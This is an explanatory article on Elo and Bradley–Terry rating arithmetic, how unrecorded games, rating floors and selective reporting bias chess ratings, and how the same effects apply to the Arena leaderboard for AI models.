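# Selective recording of games, rating inflation and voluntarily reported AI leaderboard scores

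## How ratings are computed from recorded games

An Elo rating is a number that expresses a player's strength relative to other players. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, developed the system in the 1950s. According to *The origin and accuracy of ELO rating* (Levanzov, 2026), the United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and FIDE, the International Chess Federation, adopted it in 1970. Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, has ranked AI models on a similar scale since 2023, using visitors' votes instead of game results.

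In both settings, the ratings come from a record, meaning the set of games or votes that reach whoever does the calculation. Records are often incomplete. Some games are missing because of who played them and others because of how they ended, and FIDE publishes no rating below a fixed floor. What ratings mean when only some games are logged depends on the arithmetic that turns results into ratings, because a missing game can affect a rating only through it.

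### Expected scores and the Elo update

The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two ratings. Let D be a player's rating minus the opponent's. The player's expected score E, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a rating gap of D = 100, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25) = 0.562, so the stronger player's expected score is E = 1/1.562 = 0.64. For D = 200, it is 10^(−0.5) = 0.316, so E = 0.76, and the stronger player scores roughly three points for each point the weaker player scores. A gap of 400 corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of 0.91. Levanzov writes that 400 was chosen partly for historical reasons and partly for convenience, and that Elo first assumed normally distributed performances, but later measurements favoured the logistic curve given here.

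Inverting the formula shows that a player who scores a fraction s against opponents of a known rating is performing D = 400 × log10(s/(1−s)) points above them. A score of 64% against 1500-rated players therefore indicates a strength of about 1600.

Chess federations update ratings as results come in. A player with expected score E and actual score S moves to

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

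where K, the K-factor, controls how far one game can move a rating. Take K = 20 and a 1600 player facing a 1500 player. A win brings the favourite 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 points, a draw costs 2.8 and a loss costs 12.8.

The opponent's actual score is 1 − S and expected score is 1 − E, so the opponent's rating changes by K × ((1 − S) − (1 − E)), which equals −K × (S − E). When both players have the same K-factor, one gains what the other loses, and the total number of points in the pool stays the same. The total can change when their K-factors differ. For example, if a newcomer with K = 40 beats an equally rated veteran with K = 20, the newcomer gains 20 points and the veteran loses 10, so the total rises by 10. Federations give new and young players higher K-factors so that their ratings catch up with their strength. Because these players often score better than their ratings predict, this probably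 adds points to the pool on average.

The K-factor also determines how long a game affects a player's rating. When two players have nearly equal ratings, each point of difference changes the expected score by about 0.0014. A player with K = 20 whose rating is too high therefore loses about 3% of the excess per game on average, and half of it in about 24 games. The error from one unlogged loss shrinks at the same rate if later games are logged honestly.

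### Fitting all the ratings at once

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous AI models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Each comparison is called a battle, and the site records votes that pass its checks.

Arena at first rated these battles with Elo updates. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December post by the research group then running the site, explained the change to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that fits all ratings together. Recent games should count for more in chess because players improve and decline, but most AI models stay fixed once released. LMSYS also had the whole history of battles, so it didn't need a method that updates ratings one game at a time.

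The Bradley–Terry model gives each player i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

This is the Elo curve in different units. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) converts each strength θ to the Elo scale as 1500 + (400/ln 10) × θ, so one unit of θ is worth about 174 points. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the full set of recorded results most probable. In practice this is a logistic regression with one row per vote. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar voting platform for questions about scientific literature, codes the first model in a row as +1, the second as −1 and all others as 0. Ties usually count as half a win and half a loss.

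At the best fit, each player's points in the recorded games equal the points that the fitted ratings predict for those games, although extra weights or penalty terms change this slightly. The Elo update moves ratings towards the same balance one game at a time, because S − E is the difference between the actual and predicted points in a single game. Arena describes the game-by-game version as never converging, which it counts as both a benefit and a drawback, because the ratings adapt when players change but also fluctuate when they don't.

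Elo ratings depend on the order in which games are processed, even in a two-game record. Suppose two players start at 1500 with K = 32 and win one game each. The player who wins first rises to 1516, is then a slight favourite, and loses 17.5 points in the second game, finishing at 1498.5. The other finishes at 1501.5. Reversing the order of the games swaps the final ratings. A Bradley–Terry fit rates the players equal in either case. When LMSYS used Elo, it shuffled its votes into 1,000 random orders and combined the results to get stable scores.

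The fit makes no allowance for change over time. LMSYS had been pooling votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, and separated them when it adopted the new rating model. The March 2023 version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152. LMSYS could not tell whether users really preferred the older version. The site's visitors might have changed, or the older version might have gained from being withdrawn before it could be compared with newer models.

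Arena also corrects for uneven sampling, since some pairs of models meet far more often than others. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a fit that weights each battle in inverse proportion to the probability of drawing that pair. Because of this reweighting, Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, describes the scores as unbiased however the site sets its sampling probabilities. That claim is reasonable for uneven sampling of pairs, but reweighting does not correct for missing results within a pair. If some of one model's defeats by another are absent, giving the remaining battles more weight leaves the win rate between the two just as distorted.

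### Anchors and chains of games

Adding 300 points to every rating in a pool leaves the differences between players, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Game results therefore determine only the differences between ratings, and someone has to choose an anchor, the convention that sets the zero of the scale. Chiang and colleagues fix one model's strength at 0. The United States Chess Federation set the rating of an average club player at 1500. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which AI agents trained chatbots for people to compare, set the average of all the rated models to 1000. Arena multiplies its coefficients by 400 and adds 1000, which it describes as "purely cosmetic".

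Suppose A has won 64 of 100 games against B, and B has won 64 of 100 against C. Each result implies a rating gap of 100 points. If the pool average is set at 1000, the ratings are 1100, 1000 and 900; if C is fixed at 1500, they are 1700, 1600 and 1500. Both scales predict that A would score 76% against C, although the two have never played each other.

That last prediction works only because B links them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Arena, lists three conditions that the Bradley–Terry model needs. Every player must be reachable from every other through some chain of games, the recorded comparisons must be an unbiased sample, and strength must be transitive, so that a player who beats B can be expected to beat the players B beats. If a pool splits into two groups with no games between them, raising every rating in one group by 500 points would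 fit the record just as well, so the data give no basis for comparing players across the groups.

Thin connections between groups of players cause milder problems. Levanzov gives the example of juniors in isolated countries such as Kazakhstan and Australia, who play mostly among themselves. If they all improve together, their results against one another stay the same and their ratings barely change. Their improvement shows only when they play at a world championship and turn out to be underrated.

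A single shared player can be enough to join two pools. Huang and colleagues ran one arena before a second round of training and another after it. Only NVIDIA's own Instruct version took part in both, and they measured progress by each model's distance from it. One model moved from 207 points below this reference to 35 below, two figures that could not have been compared without the common opponent. For similar reasons, a player's games can remain useful after it leaves the public list. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that battles against models no longer on display still inform the ratings of those that remain.

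Bradley–Terry ratings are finite only if recorded wins connect the players in both directions. A player who has won every recorded game, even if only because all the losses went unrecorded, has no finite rating, because raising the rating always makes the perfect record a little more probable. Statisticians add a penalty for extreme values to keep such estimates finite, but then the penalty, not the games, determines the player's rating.

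### How precise a rating is

Even a complete record leaves a rating uncertain, since a finite number of games is a sample of what the players would do over many. The size of the uncertainty follows from the formula for D. For n decisive games against an equal opponent, the fraction scored has a standard error of 0.5/√n. At a score of one half, each extra percentage point is worth about 6.95 rating points (the slope is 400/ln 10 divided by ¼, or 695 points per unit of score). Multiplying the two gives

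standard error ≈ 695 × 0.5/√n ≈ 347/√n

The standard error for 3,000 decisive votes is 347/54.8, or about 6 points. For nine decisive games it is 116 points, and if a quarter of the nine games are draws it falls to about 100, because draws make the results vary less. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side, so nine chess games estimate a player's rating only to within about 200 points either way.

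These figures assume that the opponents' ratings are known exactly, so they slightly understate the uncertainty. Errors also accumulate along a chain of comparisons. In the example of A, B and C, each 100-point gap has a standard error of 36, while the inferred 200-point gap between A and C has a standard error of 51. Games between unequal opponents are also less informative. At a gap of 400 points, the same number of games leaves an error about 1.7 times as large as between equals, which is one reason arenas steer votes towards closely matched models.

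In March 2025, Singh and colleagues tested the size of the noise directly by submitting two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Arena without disclosing that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with an interval of about 20 points either way. A thousand votes, the minimum at which Arena lists a model, should give a 95% interval of about that width. The 17-point difference is close to one standard error of the difference between two such scores, so a gap of this size is ordinary sampling noise, but it was enough to put four other models between the copies.

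Arena used to estimate its intervals by bootstrapping, drawing many random resamples of the votes and refitting the ratings each time. In July 2025 it switched to an equation that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing. Both methods measure only the scatter among recorded votes and do not account for missing ones.

### Upward bias and rating inflation

Chess players and AI researchers both use "inflated" in two senses. It can mean that a particular rating is biased upward, so that it is higher than the complete record would give on the same scale. It can also refer to rating inflation, a change in the scale itself in which a given rating comes to represent less skill over time. Deflation is the reverse of rating inflation.

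To illustrate the first with the three players from before, suppose that half of A's 36 losses to B are not recorded. A then appears to have won 64 of 82 games, or 78%, and the rating gap between A and B grows from 100 points to 220. How this error appears in the published ratings depends on the anchor.

| Player | Complete record, average set at 1000 | Half of A's losses missing, average set at 1000 | Half of A's losses missing, C fixed at 900 |
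|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1180 | 1220 |
| B | 1000 | 960 | 1000 |
| C | 900 | 860 | 900 |

If C's rating is held fixed, A's rating is 120 points too high and no other rating is affected. If the average is held fixed instead, A's rating is 80 points too high and B's and C's are each 40 points too low, even though all of C's games are in the record. Checking the average would not reveal these errors, because it stays the same.

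Collecting more games under the same selective recording makes the estimated rating gap look more precise without making it more accurate. With the 82 logged games, the estimated gap of 220 points has a standard error of 46. Ten times as many games would reduce the standard error to 15, but the estimate would still be 120 points off.

Ratings can inflate even when every game is recorded. If a fourth player joins who is 100 points weaker than C, and the pool average is kept at 1000, the ratings of A, B and C each rise by 50 points, A's from 1100 to 1150, although none of them plays any better. Strong newcomers have the opposite effect. Arena had a similar problem with its scores for AI agents, which it computes from signals in user sessions and not from votes alone. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, it now ties these scores to a fixed set of established models, so that a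 score does not drop merely because the field has improved.

Chess ratings have no fixed average, so the scale can drift as players come and go. Levanzov attributes the deflation of recent years mainly to the many beginners who took up competitive chess after the pandemic began. They received low initial ratings, improved quickly, and took rating points from established opponents who were playing as well as ever. This would have shifted the scale even if every game had been recorded correctly.

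Levanzov writes that leading players' ratings rose from 2630–2730 to 2700–2800 during the 1990s and 2000s, and describes this as a kind of inflation. He attributes the rise partly to stronger play, thanks to chess engines and databases, and partly to the admission of lower-rated players to the pool. Only the second cause is inflation in the strict sense. Ratings alone cannot separate the two, because each game compares players' strength on the same date.

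## Sorting missing games by why they are missing

To judge how far to trust a rating, an auditor should first ask what determined whether each game was recorded. A flood that destroys half of a chess club's score sheets makes its ratings less precise. But if one member throws away half the score sheets from games they lost, their rating will be about 120 points too high, no matter how many games the club collects.

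Statisticians describe this difference using a distinction Donald Rubin introduced in the 1970s. Missing data are ignorable if, given everything the record contains, the chance that an item is missing does not depend on its value, and an analyst can then fit the usual model to the remaining data. Otherwise, the missing data are non-ignorable. In a rating pool, the unseen value is the result of a game, so the practical test is whether the game would have been just as likely to be recorded if it had ended the other way.

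It helps to find out whether the person who decided whether to record a game already knew the result. The rating regulations that FIDE (2023) has applied since March 2024 normally require organisers to register a tournament at least three days before it starts. With few exceptions, a game counts once both players have made a move, so a player in a lost position cannot keep the game from counting by walking out. The decision to submit the tournament report still comes after the results are known, and FIDE does not rate the tournament if the report misses the third rating list after the event.

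A decision made before the game can also bias the rating if it depends on something that affects the result and is not in the record. For example, a player who scores 64% against 1500-rated opponents when rested and 50% when tired, and who is tired half the time, scores 57% overall, which corresponds to a rating of 1549. If the player enters rated events only when rested, the rating will settle at 1600. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give a medical example of this kind of hidden selection. A study that compares a hospital's liver cancer patients with a random sample of healthy Americans also compares people who seek out medical care with people who may not.

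### Selection by player or pairing

Selection by player leaves out games because of who took part, such as when a federation rates only its own members. Selection by pairing leaves out games because of the combination of players, such as when a site rarely matches strong players with weak ones.

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, neither kind biases the estimated differences among the remaining players. Under the model, the probability of each result depends only on the two players' strengths. At the true strengths, the expected points therefore equal the predicted points in any set of games chosen without regard to results. Since the fit looks for ratings at which actual and predicted points balance, it approaches the true differences as games accumulate, provided that the recorded games still connect the players. King and Zeng state the general rule for logistic regression: estimates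 approach the truth if researchers sample at random within groups defined by the explanatory variables. In a rating calculation, those variables are the identities of the two players. (Logistic estimates from fewer than about 200 observations have a small bias of their own, whether or not anything is missing.)

Leaving out all of one player's games makes the estimated gaps between the other players less precise. Suppose that A, B and C have true ratings of 1100, 1000 and 900, and that each pair has played 100 games. The estimated gap between A and B has a standard error of about 30 points, because their games against C provide indirect evidence about it. Without C's games the standard error is 36, but the estimate still centres on 100 points. Leaving C out also removes the lowest rating, which changes the average of the list but not the gap between A and B.

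### When the rating model is wrong

These guarantees fail if no single set of ratings describes every pairing. Suppose A scores 64% against B, and B scores 64% against C. The formula then predicts that A will score 76% against C, but A scores only 64%. The table gives the Bradley–Terry gaps when each recorded pair has played the same number of games.

| Games in the record | A above B | B above C | A above C |
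|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs | 67 | 67 | 134 |
| A–B and B–C | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| A–B and A–C | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A–C and B–C | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A–B only | 100 | – | – |

Without the B–C games, B and C appear equally strong, even though nobody has withheld a result. Leaving out C altogether widens the gap between A and B from 67 points to 100.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that whenever the true log-odds between players cannot all be expressed exactly as differences between ratings, at least two schedules of pairings lead to different long-run ratings. Their proof uses schedules in which only one chain of games connects any two players, so the rating gap equals the sum of the log-odds along that chain. If two chains between the same players have different sums, their schedules give different gaps. In the example,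 the chain from A through B to C gives a gap of 200 points, while direct games between A and C give 100. Playing more games on the same schedule does not remove the discrepancy.

The choice of pairings can even reverse the order of two players. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, constructed five players with a clear order of strength, in which player 2 beats player 3 in 60% of games. Their record contains only the pairings 1–2, 2–4, 4–5 and 3–5. Player 3 meets only player 5 and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 would also win 99% of games against player 5, but instead plays player 4, winning 70%, and player 1, losing 99%. Ratings fitted to this record put player 3 about 640 points above player 2. In a simulated record of 10,000 games, the bootstrap intervals for the two ratings were far apart, so the mistake could not be detected from the usual error bars. If every pair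 met equally often, the fit would rank the players by average win rate and put them in the right order.

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of results, including 11.6 million online chess games and 1.5 million Arena battles, and rejected it for all of them. In most cases they estimated ratings from half the games and checked whether those ratings improved a Bradley–Terry fit to the other half. If the model were right, the ratings would not improve the fit. But with this many games, a test can detect departures too small to matter. On the Arena data, a method that tracked a separate win rate for every pair predicted votes no better than Elo ratings did. Selection by pairing is therefore probably a minor problem when most pairs meet often, and a more serious one when a few pairings link large parts of a pool.

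Rating rules can also make expected scores inaccurate. For players rated below 2650, FIDE treats any gap of more than 400 points as a gap of 400, which limits the favourite's expected score to 92%. FIDE's conversion table gives 98% for a gap of 600. If 98% is right, a favourite with K = 20 gains an average of 1.2 points per game against opponents rated 600 points lower, and can become overrated by playing many of them. If the favourite scores only 92% against them, there is no average gain.

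### Selection by result

In selection by result, a game's chance of reaching the record depends on how it ended. The simplest case is a player who logs every win but logs each loss only with probability l. Leaving draws aside, let R be the player's true rating, Q the opponent's rating and p the player's probability of winning. Then

p / (1 − p) = 10^((R − Q)/400)

Out of N games, the record receives on average Np wins and N(1 − p)l losses. The recorded odds are therefore

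p / ((1 − p)l) = (1/l) × 10^((R − Q)/400) = 10^((R + 400 × log10(1/l) − Q)/400)

A player who logs every game and is rated 400 × log10(1/l) points higher would have the same odds. The shift does not depend on Q, so it is the same against every opponent, and the fit adds it to the player's rating.

| Share of losses logged | Points added to the rating | Recorded score of a player who really scores 50% |
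|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 53% |
| 75% | 50 | 57% |
| 50% | 120 | 67% |
| 25% | 241 | 80% |
| 10% | 400 | 91% |

If the player also leaves out some wins, logging them with probability w, the shift becomes 400 × log10(w/l). A player who forgets to log half of all games, regardless of result, therefore keeps the right rating, while one who logs every loss but hides half the wins to qualify for a weaker section of a tournament loses 120 points.

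Draws reduce the rating inflation if the player logs all of them. A player who wins 40% of games, draws 20% and loses 40% gains 89 points by hiding half the losses. With 20% wins, 60% draws and 20% losses, as might happen between cautious masters, the same omission adds only 39 points.

Statisticians know this shift from studies that deliberately select by outcome. An epidemiologist studying a rare disease may recruit every patient with it and only a small fraction of people without it. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that researchers can apply ordinary logistic regression to such data as if they had followed people forward in time. According to King and Zeng, economists usually credit the result to Manski and Lerman (1977), who credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden.

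The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) uses Bayes' rule to prove that if a study includes people with a disease with probability p₁ and people without it with probability p₀, the sampled data still follow a logistic model. Only the constant term changes, by ln(p₁/p₀). For games, wins replace cases of disease and losses replace non-cases. If every win is recorded (p₁ = 1) and each loss is recorded with probability l (p₀ = l), the change is ln(1/l), which is 400 × log10(1/l) on the Elo scale.

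This result is convenient for epidemiologists, who mainly want to know the effects of risk factors and can do without the constant term. But in a set of games played by one person against opponents of known strength, the constant term is that person's strength, so the error falls entirely on the quantity a rating is meant to measure.

### Why the record cannot reveal withheld losses

The same argument works when everyone withholds losses. Suppose each player i logs a loss with probability lᵢ, which may differ between players but does not depend on the opponent. A win by i over j is a loss for j, so it reaches the record with probability lⱼ. The recorded odds of i against j are

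(P(i beats j) × lⱼ) / (P(j beats i) × lᵢ) = 10^((Rᵢ′ − Rⱼ′)/400), where Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ + 400 × log10(1/lᵢ)

The recorded results thus follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the shifted ratings R′ in place of the true ratings R. A player of strength 1600 who logs everything has the same distribution of recorded results as a player of strength 1480 who logs only half the losses, so no goodness-of-fit test can tell them apart, even with unlimited games. If all players log the same share of their losses, the shifts cancel and the rating differences are correct.

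Correcting the ratings requires information from outside the record, such as how many games each player actually played. Weaker information may still put bounds on the withheld losses. *Linear Model and Extensions* makes a similar point about medical studies, where researchers cannot estimate the constant term without knowing the two sampling probabilities.

The logistic curve is the only one under which hiding a fixed share of losses looks exactly like being a stronger player, according to a 2001 proof by Kagan that the textbook cites. Under the normal curve that Elo first assumed, hiding half of one's losses would add about 120 points against equal opponents but only about 95 against opponents some 380 points weaker. An auditor could in principle look for this difference, but the textbook's comparison shows that the two curves, suitably scaled, never differ by more than about 0.9 percentage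 points. Telling them apart would take on the order of 10,000 games at a single rating gap.

Withholding is easier to notice if it depends on the opponent. In the earlier example, players A, B and C have true ratings of 1100, 1000 and 900. If A hides half of the losses to C but none of the losses to B, the recorded gaps are 100 points between A and B, 100 between B and C, and 320 between A and C. No set of ratings fits all three gaps. Genuine intransitivity could produce the same pattern, so the misfit is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove withholding.

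If the rating model was already wrong, withholding games can also distort comparisons between other players. *Local case-control sampling* (2013), a paper on sampling from unbalanced data, warns that selecting data by outcome then generally gives different estimates from the full data. In the earlier example, A scores 64% against both B and C, and the complete record puts A 67 points above B and B 67 points above C. If A logs only half of its losses, these gaps become 184 and 77. B's lead over C grows by 10 points even though every game between them is in the record.

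### Where the points go

Elo updates produce the same shift gradually. A player who hides losses stops gaining points when the expected gains from wins equal the expected costs of logged losses:

p × (1 − E) = (1 − p) × l × E

This rearranges to E/(1 − E) = p/((1 − p)l), the recorded odds derived above. With K = 20, at first a player who hides half their losses to equal opponents gains an average of 2.5 points per game played. The gain falls towards zero as the excess gap approaches 120 points.

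These points come from other players. When two players have the same K-factor, a rated game only transfers points between them, and hiding a loss prevents that transfer. If a 1600 player with K = 20 hides a loss to a 1500 player, the 1600 player keeps 12.8 points that the 1500 player should have received. The 1500 player's later games then spread the shortfall through the pool. In a well-mixed pool of 1,000 players, a player who hides half of their losses eventually ends up about 120 points too high, and the other 999 are each about 0.12 points too low.

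Withholding therefore does not raise the average rating when everyone has the same K-factor. When K-factors differ, withholding can raise or lower the total. If a newcomer with K = 40 hides a loss to an equally rated veteran with K = 20, the newcomer keeps 20 points and the veteran misses out on a gain of 10, so the total is 10 points higher than with honest reporting. If the veteran hides a loss to the newcomer, the total is 10 points lower. So a general rise in ratings is weak evidence that players are hiding losses.

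### Stopping while ahead

Players can also influence their records by choosing when to stop. Suppose a player of 1500 strength faces 1500-rated opponents, stopping after a win in the first game but playing a second after a loss. Ignoring draws, half of these sessions end 1–0, a quarter end 1–1 and a quarter end 0–2. The average score per session is 62.5%, which would suggest a rating of 1589. But 100 such sessions contain, on average, 75 wins and 75 losses, so fitting a rating to all the games together gives the correct value of 1500.

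The pooled record works because it contains every game played and the decision to stop depended only on results already in it, so the games the player never started are ignorable in Rubin's sense. Elo updates give a similar result. With K = 20 and a starting rating of 1500, the player finishes a session at 1510 half the time, at 1500.3 a quarter of the time and at 1480.3 a quarter of the time, for an average of 1500.1. A player who retires while ahead keeps the extra 10 points because no later games correct them, but players who retire after two losses offset this in the average.

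FIDE's regulations include a stopping rule for matches over a fixed number of games. FIDE does not rate games played after one side has won the match, unless the organisers have arranged otherwise in advance. Suppose a favourite who wins 64% of games plays many best-of-three matches without draws. The favourite's average score per match is 66%, because a 2–0 win counts as 100%, but the favourite still wins only 64% of the rated games.

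The bias returns if the player decides what to report after seeing how a session ended. If the player who goes home after a first win reports only the sessions that finished ahead, the record contains only wins and the fitted rating has no upper limit. Reporting only the best of several sessions also biases the rating upwards, by an amount that depends on the number of sessions.

### FIDE's rule on newcomers who score zero

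For decades, FIDE's own regulations excluded some games because of their results. In the 1980s, FIDE disregarded all games against an unrated player who scored zero in a tournament. The FIDE handbook (2003) extended this to unrated players who scored less than one point, after a 2002 decision by FIDE's General Assembly. The next wording, "zero or half", meant the same thing. A later version applied only when a player scored zero in their first tournament, but it still disregarded the opponents' results as well as the newcomer's.

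The original rule could remove only games that the rated opponents had won. If any of them drew with or lost to the newcomer, the newcomer's score was no longer zero and all the games counted. The rule mattered mainly in all-play-all tournaments, because in other formats FIDE already ignored rated players' games against unrated opponents.

In the 1980s, FIDE usually assigned an unrated man a nominal rating of 2200 when calculating his opponents' results. An opponent rated 2350 had an expected score of 70%, so with K = 15 a win was worth 4.5 points. If the newcomer scored zero, the opponent did not receive them. (FIDE worked from the tournament's average rating, so the actual figures differed slightly from this game-by-game calculation.)

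The effect on accuracy depended on the newcomer's true strength. Suppose that strength was 2000 and the newcomer played nine games, without draws, against opponents correctly rated at 2350. FIDE's table gives each opponent an 89% chance of winning. An opponent's loss always counted, but a win counted only if the newcomer won at least one of the other eight games, which had a probability of 1 − 0.89^8, or 61%. The table below gives the average rating change per game for one of these opponents.

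| Rating assigned to the newcomer | All games counted | Zero scores disregarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2000, the true strength | 0 | −0.6 |
| 2200, the nominal rating | +2.9 | +1.3 |

The rule lowered the opponents' ratings in both cases, by 0.6 or 1.6 points per game. This introduced a downward bias when the newcomer's rating was accurate, but with the nominal 2200 it removed more than half of a gain that the opponents had not earned. Extending the rule to newcomers who scored half a point also protected the player who had drawn with them. At the nominal rating, a 2350 player with K = 15 avoided a loss of 3 points, while each player who had won missed a gain of 4.5.

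Since March 2024, FIDE's rule of disregarding a newcomer's zero score in a first event has affected only the newcomer (FIDE, 2023). Under the current regulations, a rated player's rating changes only for games against other rated players. Because the regulations leave out games against unrated opponents whatever the result, they select games by player, which causes no bias if the rating model is correct.

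A newcomer's first rating can be much higher if FIDE disregards a first event in which they scored zero. FIDE calculates the rating from the newcomer's games against rated players plus two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents. Suppose a newcomer loses all five games of a first event to 1600-rated players, then scores two points from five games against similar opponents in a second event. With the first event disregarded, the newcomer has 3 points from 7 games, including the imaginary draws, against an average rating of 1657. FIDE's table converts this to a rating of 1607. If all ten real games counted, the score would be 3 out of 12 against an average of 1633, giving a rating of 1440. Another newcomer with the same total, who scores half a point in the first event and one and a half in the second, is rated 1440, which is 167 points lower, because the early draw makes the first event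 count.

Disregarding a zero score once had a statistical purpose, because a player who has lost every game has no finite fitted rating. The two imaginary draws now solve that problem. With those draws added, the five losses alone would give the newcomer 1 point out of 7 and a rating of 1348. That is below FIDE's minimum of 1400, so the newcomer would remain unrated until they had better results.

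## When weak players and their games are left out

FIDE's rating floor, now 1400, has changed eight times since 1970. For more than two decades it was so high that FIDE's rating list contained few players below master strength. Leaving out weak players can raise the average of a list while every rating on it stays correct. It can also shift all the ratings by the same amount, or add surplus points to the pool and cause rating inflation. These three effects are easy to confuse, but they have different causes and remedies.

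### How a floor changes the average

Suppose that the strengths of all tournament players follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 300, and that a federation lists only the players above 2200. The floor is then z = (2200 − 1500)/300 = 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Let φ be the height of the standard normal curve at z, Q the share of the curve above z, and λ the ratio φ/Q. For the listed players,

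average = 1500 + 300λ

standard deviation = 300 × √(1 + zλ − λ²)

About 1% of the players make the list (Q = 0.0098). With λ = 2.67, their average rating is 2301 and their standard deviation is 93. The list looks much stronger and more uniform than the population, although nobody's rating has changed.

The early FIDE list was similar. In the 1980s, players above 2200 were perhaps the top 1% of a typical national federation. FIDE published a man's rating only if it was above 2200, and only after he had played nine rated games and performed above that level. Women had a separate list with a floor of 1900. If men and women had both followed the normal distribution above, the listed men would have averaged 2301 and the listed women 2039, a gap of 262 points due entirely to the two floors.

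The dates in the next table come from Wolf (2021), *A look at the Elo ratings in the year 2021*. The last three columns apply each floor to the same hypothetical population.

| In force from | Floor | Share of players listed | Average of those listed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2200 | 1% | 2301 | 93 |
| January 1993 | 2005 | 5% | 2129 | 111 |
| January 1999 | 2000 | 5% | 2124 | 111 |
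| October 2001 | 1800 | 16% | 1958 | 134 |
| July 2004 | 1600 | 37% | 1806 | 164 |
| January 2006 | 1400 | 63% | 1680 | 200 |
| September 2009 | 1200 | 84% | 1586 | 238 |
| August 2012 | 1000 | 95% | 1531 | 271 |

(For the 1200 floor, Chess Daily News gave an earlier date, 1 July 2009.)

In this example, lowering the floor from 2200 to 1000 takes 770 points off the average without any deflation. Wolf makes the same point about the real list, whose average fell by about 300 points in the ten years to 2021, much more than the 55 points between the last two rows of the table. Weaker players join over the years after the floor drops, as they enter rated events, and in the 2010s a great many schoolchildren joined at the bottom of the list. The number of players rated 2200 or higher hardly changed. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, counted between 20,000 and 21,000 of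 them on every January list from 2010.

The average of a whole list is therefore a poor measure of inflation. Jeff Sonas, a statistician who has advised FIDE for many years, prefers to follow the rating at a fixed rank, such as 100th in the world. Adding beginners does not affect that rating, although an influx of strong players would.

### What happens if the average is fixed

FIDE does not reset its average, so listed players keep their ratings when the floor moves. In a pool that uses its average as the anchor, a weak newcomer raises everyone else's rating, as in the earlier example of a fourth player, and leaving weak players out lowers it. Suppose a share q of the players drops out of the record, and these players are on average d points weaker than the pool as a whole. The average of the remaining players is then higher by

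q × d / (1 − q)

To bring the average back to its set value, the calculation has to subtract this amount from every remaining rating.

Suppose C's games are missing from the pool of A, B and C, and the average is set at 1000. C is one third of the pool (q) and is rated 100 points below its average (d), so A falls from 1100 to 1050 and B from 1000 to 950. In the normally distributed population, leaving out the weakest tenth of players would lower everyone else's rating by about 58 points. Leaving out everyone below 2200 would lower the remaining ratings by 801 points, and a 2300-rated master would be listed at about 1500.

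The shift causes problems only when someone compares ratings from different dates or lists. An AI leaderboard that keeps its average rating fixed has the same problem if it drops weak older models from the calculation.

Fixing the rating of one reference player prevents the shift, provided that player's games stay in the record. If B's rating is fixed at 1000, A stays at 1100 with or without C. But any change in B's strength then appears in the other ratings. If B improves by 30 points, A and C each seem to get 30 points worse. Using the average of several stable players as the reference reduces this risk.

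### How luck lifts players over the floor

A rating floor selects by result, because a newcomer's early games count towards a published rating only if they went well. The federation doesn't know the newcomer's true strength, so it uses a first rating based on a few games and lists the newcomer if that rating reaches the floor. If the floor were applied to true strength instead, it would select only by player.

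A first rating based on nine games has a standard error of about 100 points. For players with a true strength of 2100, a floor of 2200 is therefore one standard error above their strength. About 16% of them get over it, and their first ratings average 2253, which is 153 points too high. The first ratings of the other 84% average 29 points too low. These errors would cancel out if the federation listed everyone, but with the floor only the lucky players enter the pool.

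| True strength | Chance of a first rating above 2200 | Average first rating of those listed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2% | 2237 | 237 |
| 2100 | 16% | 2253 | 153 |
| 2200 | 50% | 2280 | 80 |
| 2300 | 84% | 2329 | 29 |
| 2400 | 98% | 2406 | 6 |

In *Rating inflation*, Sonas (2009) used this argument to explain why top ratings had been rising. He credited it to Nick Faulks, who had put it forward that year at a FIDE ratings meeting in Athens. The overrated newcomers then score worse than their ratings predict, and their excess points pass to their opponents.

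How many points stay in the pool depends on the K-factors and on when the newcomer leaves the list. In the 1980s FIDE published two lists a year and used the published rating for every game in between. Suppose a newcomer with a true strength of 2100 enters at 2253 and plays 20 games before the next list, all against opponents correctly rated at 2253. The newcomer's expected score is 50%, but they score 29%. With K = 25, they lose 5.2 points per game, or 103 points in total. If the opponents have K = 15, they gain 62 points between them. The newcomer's rating is now about 2150, too low for the next list, but the 62 points remain with opponents who are no stronger than before.

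Sonas counted about 4,600 active players on the list in January 1985. A hundred newcomers like this one would have raised the other players' ratings by an average of 1.3 points.

The same player may add surplus points to the rating pool more than once. Under FIDE's recent regulations, set out in the 2023 draft, players who fall below the rating floor become unrated again. If another lucky run later earns them a new initial rating, it can again be too high, and they can lose the extra points to their opponents.

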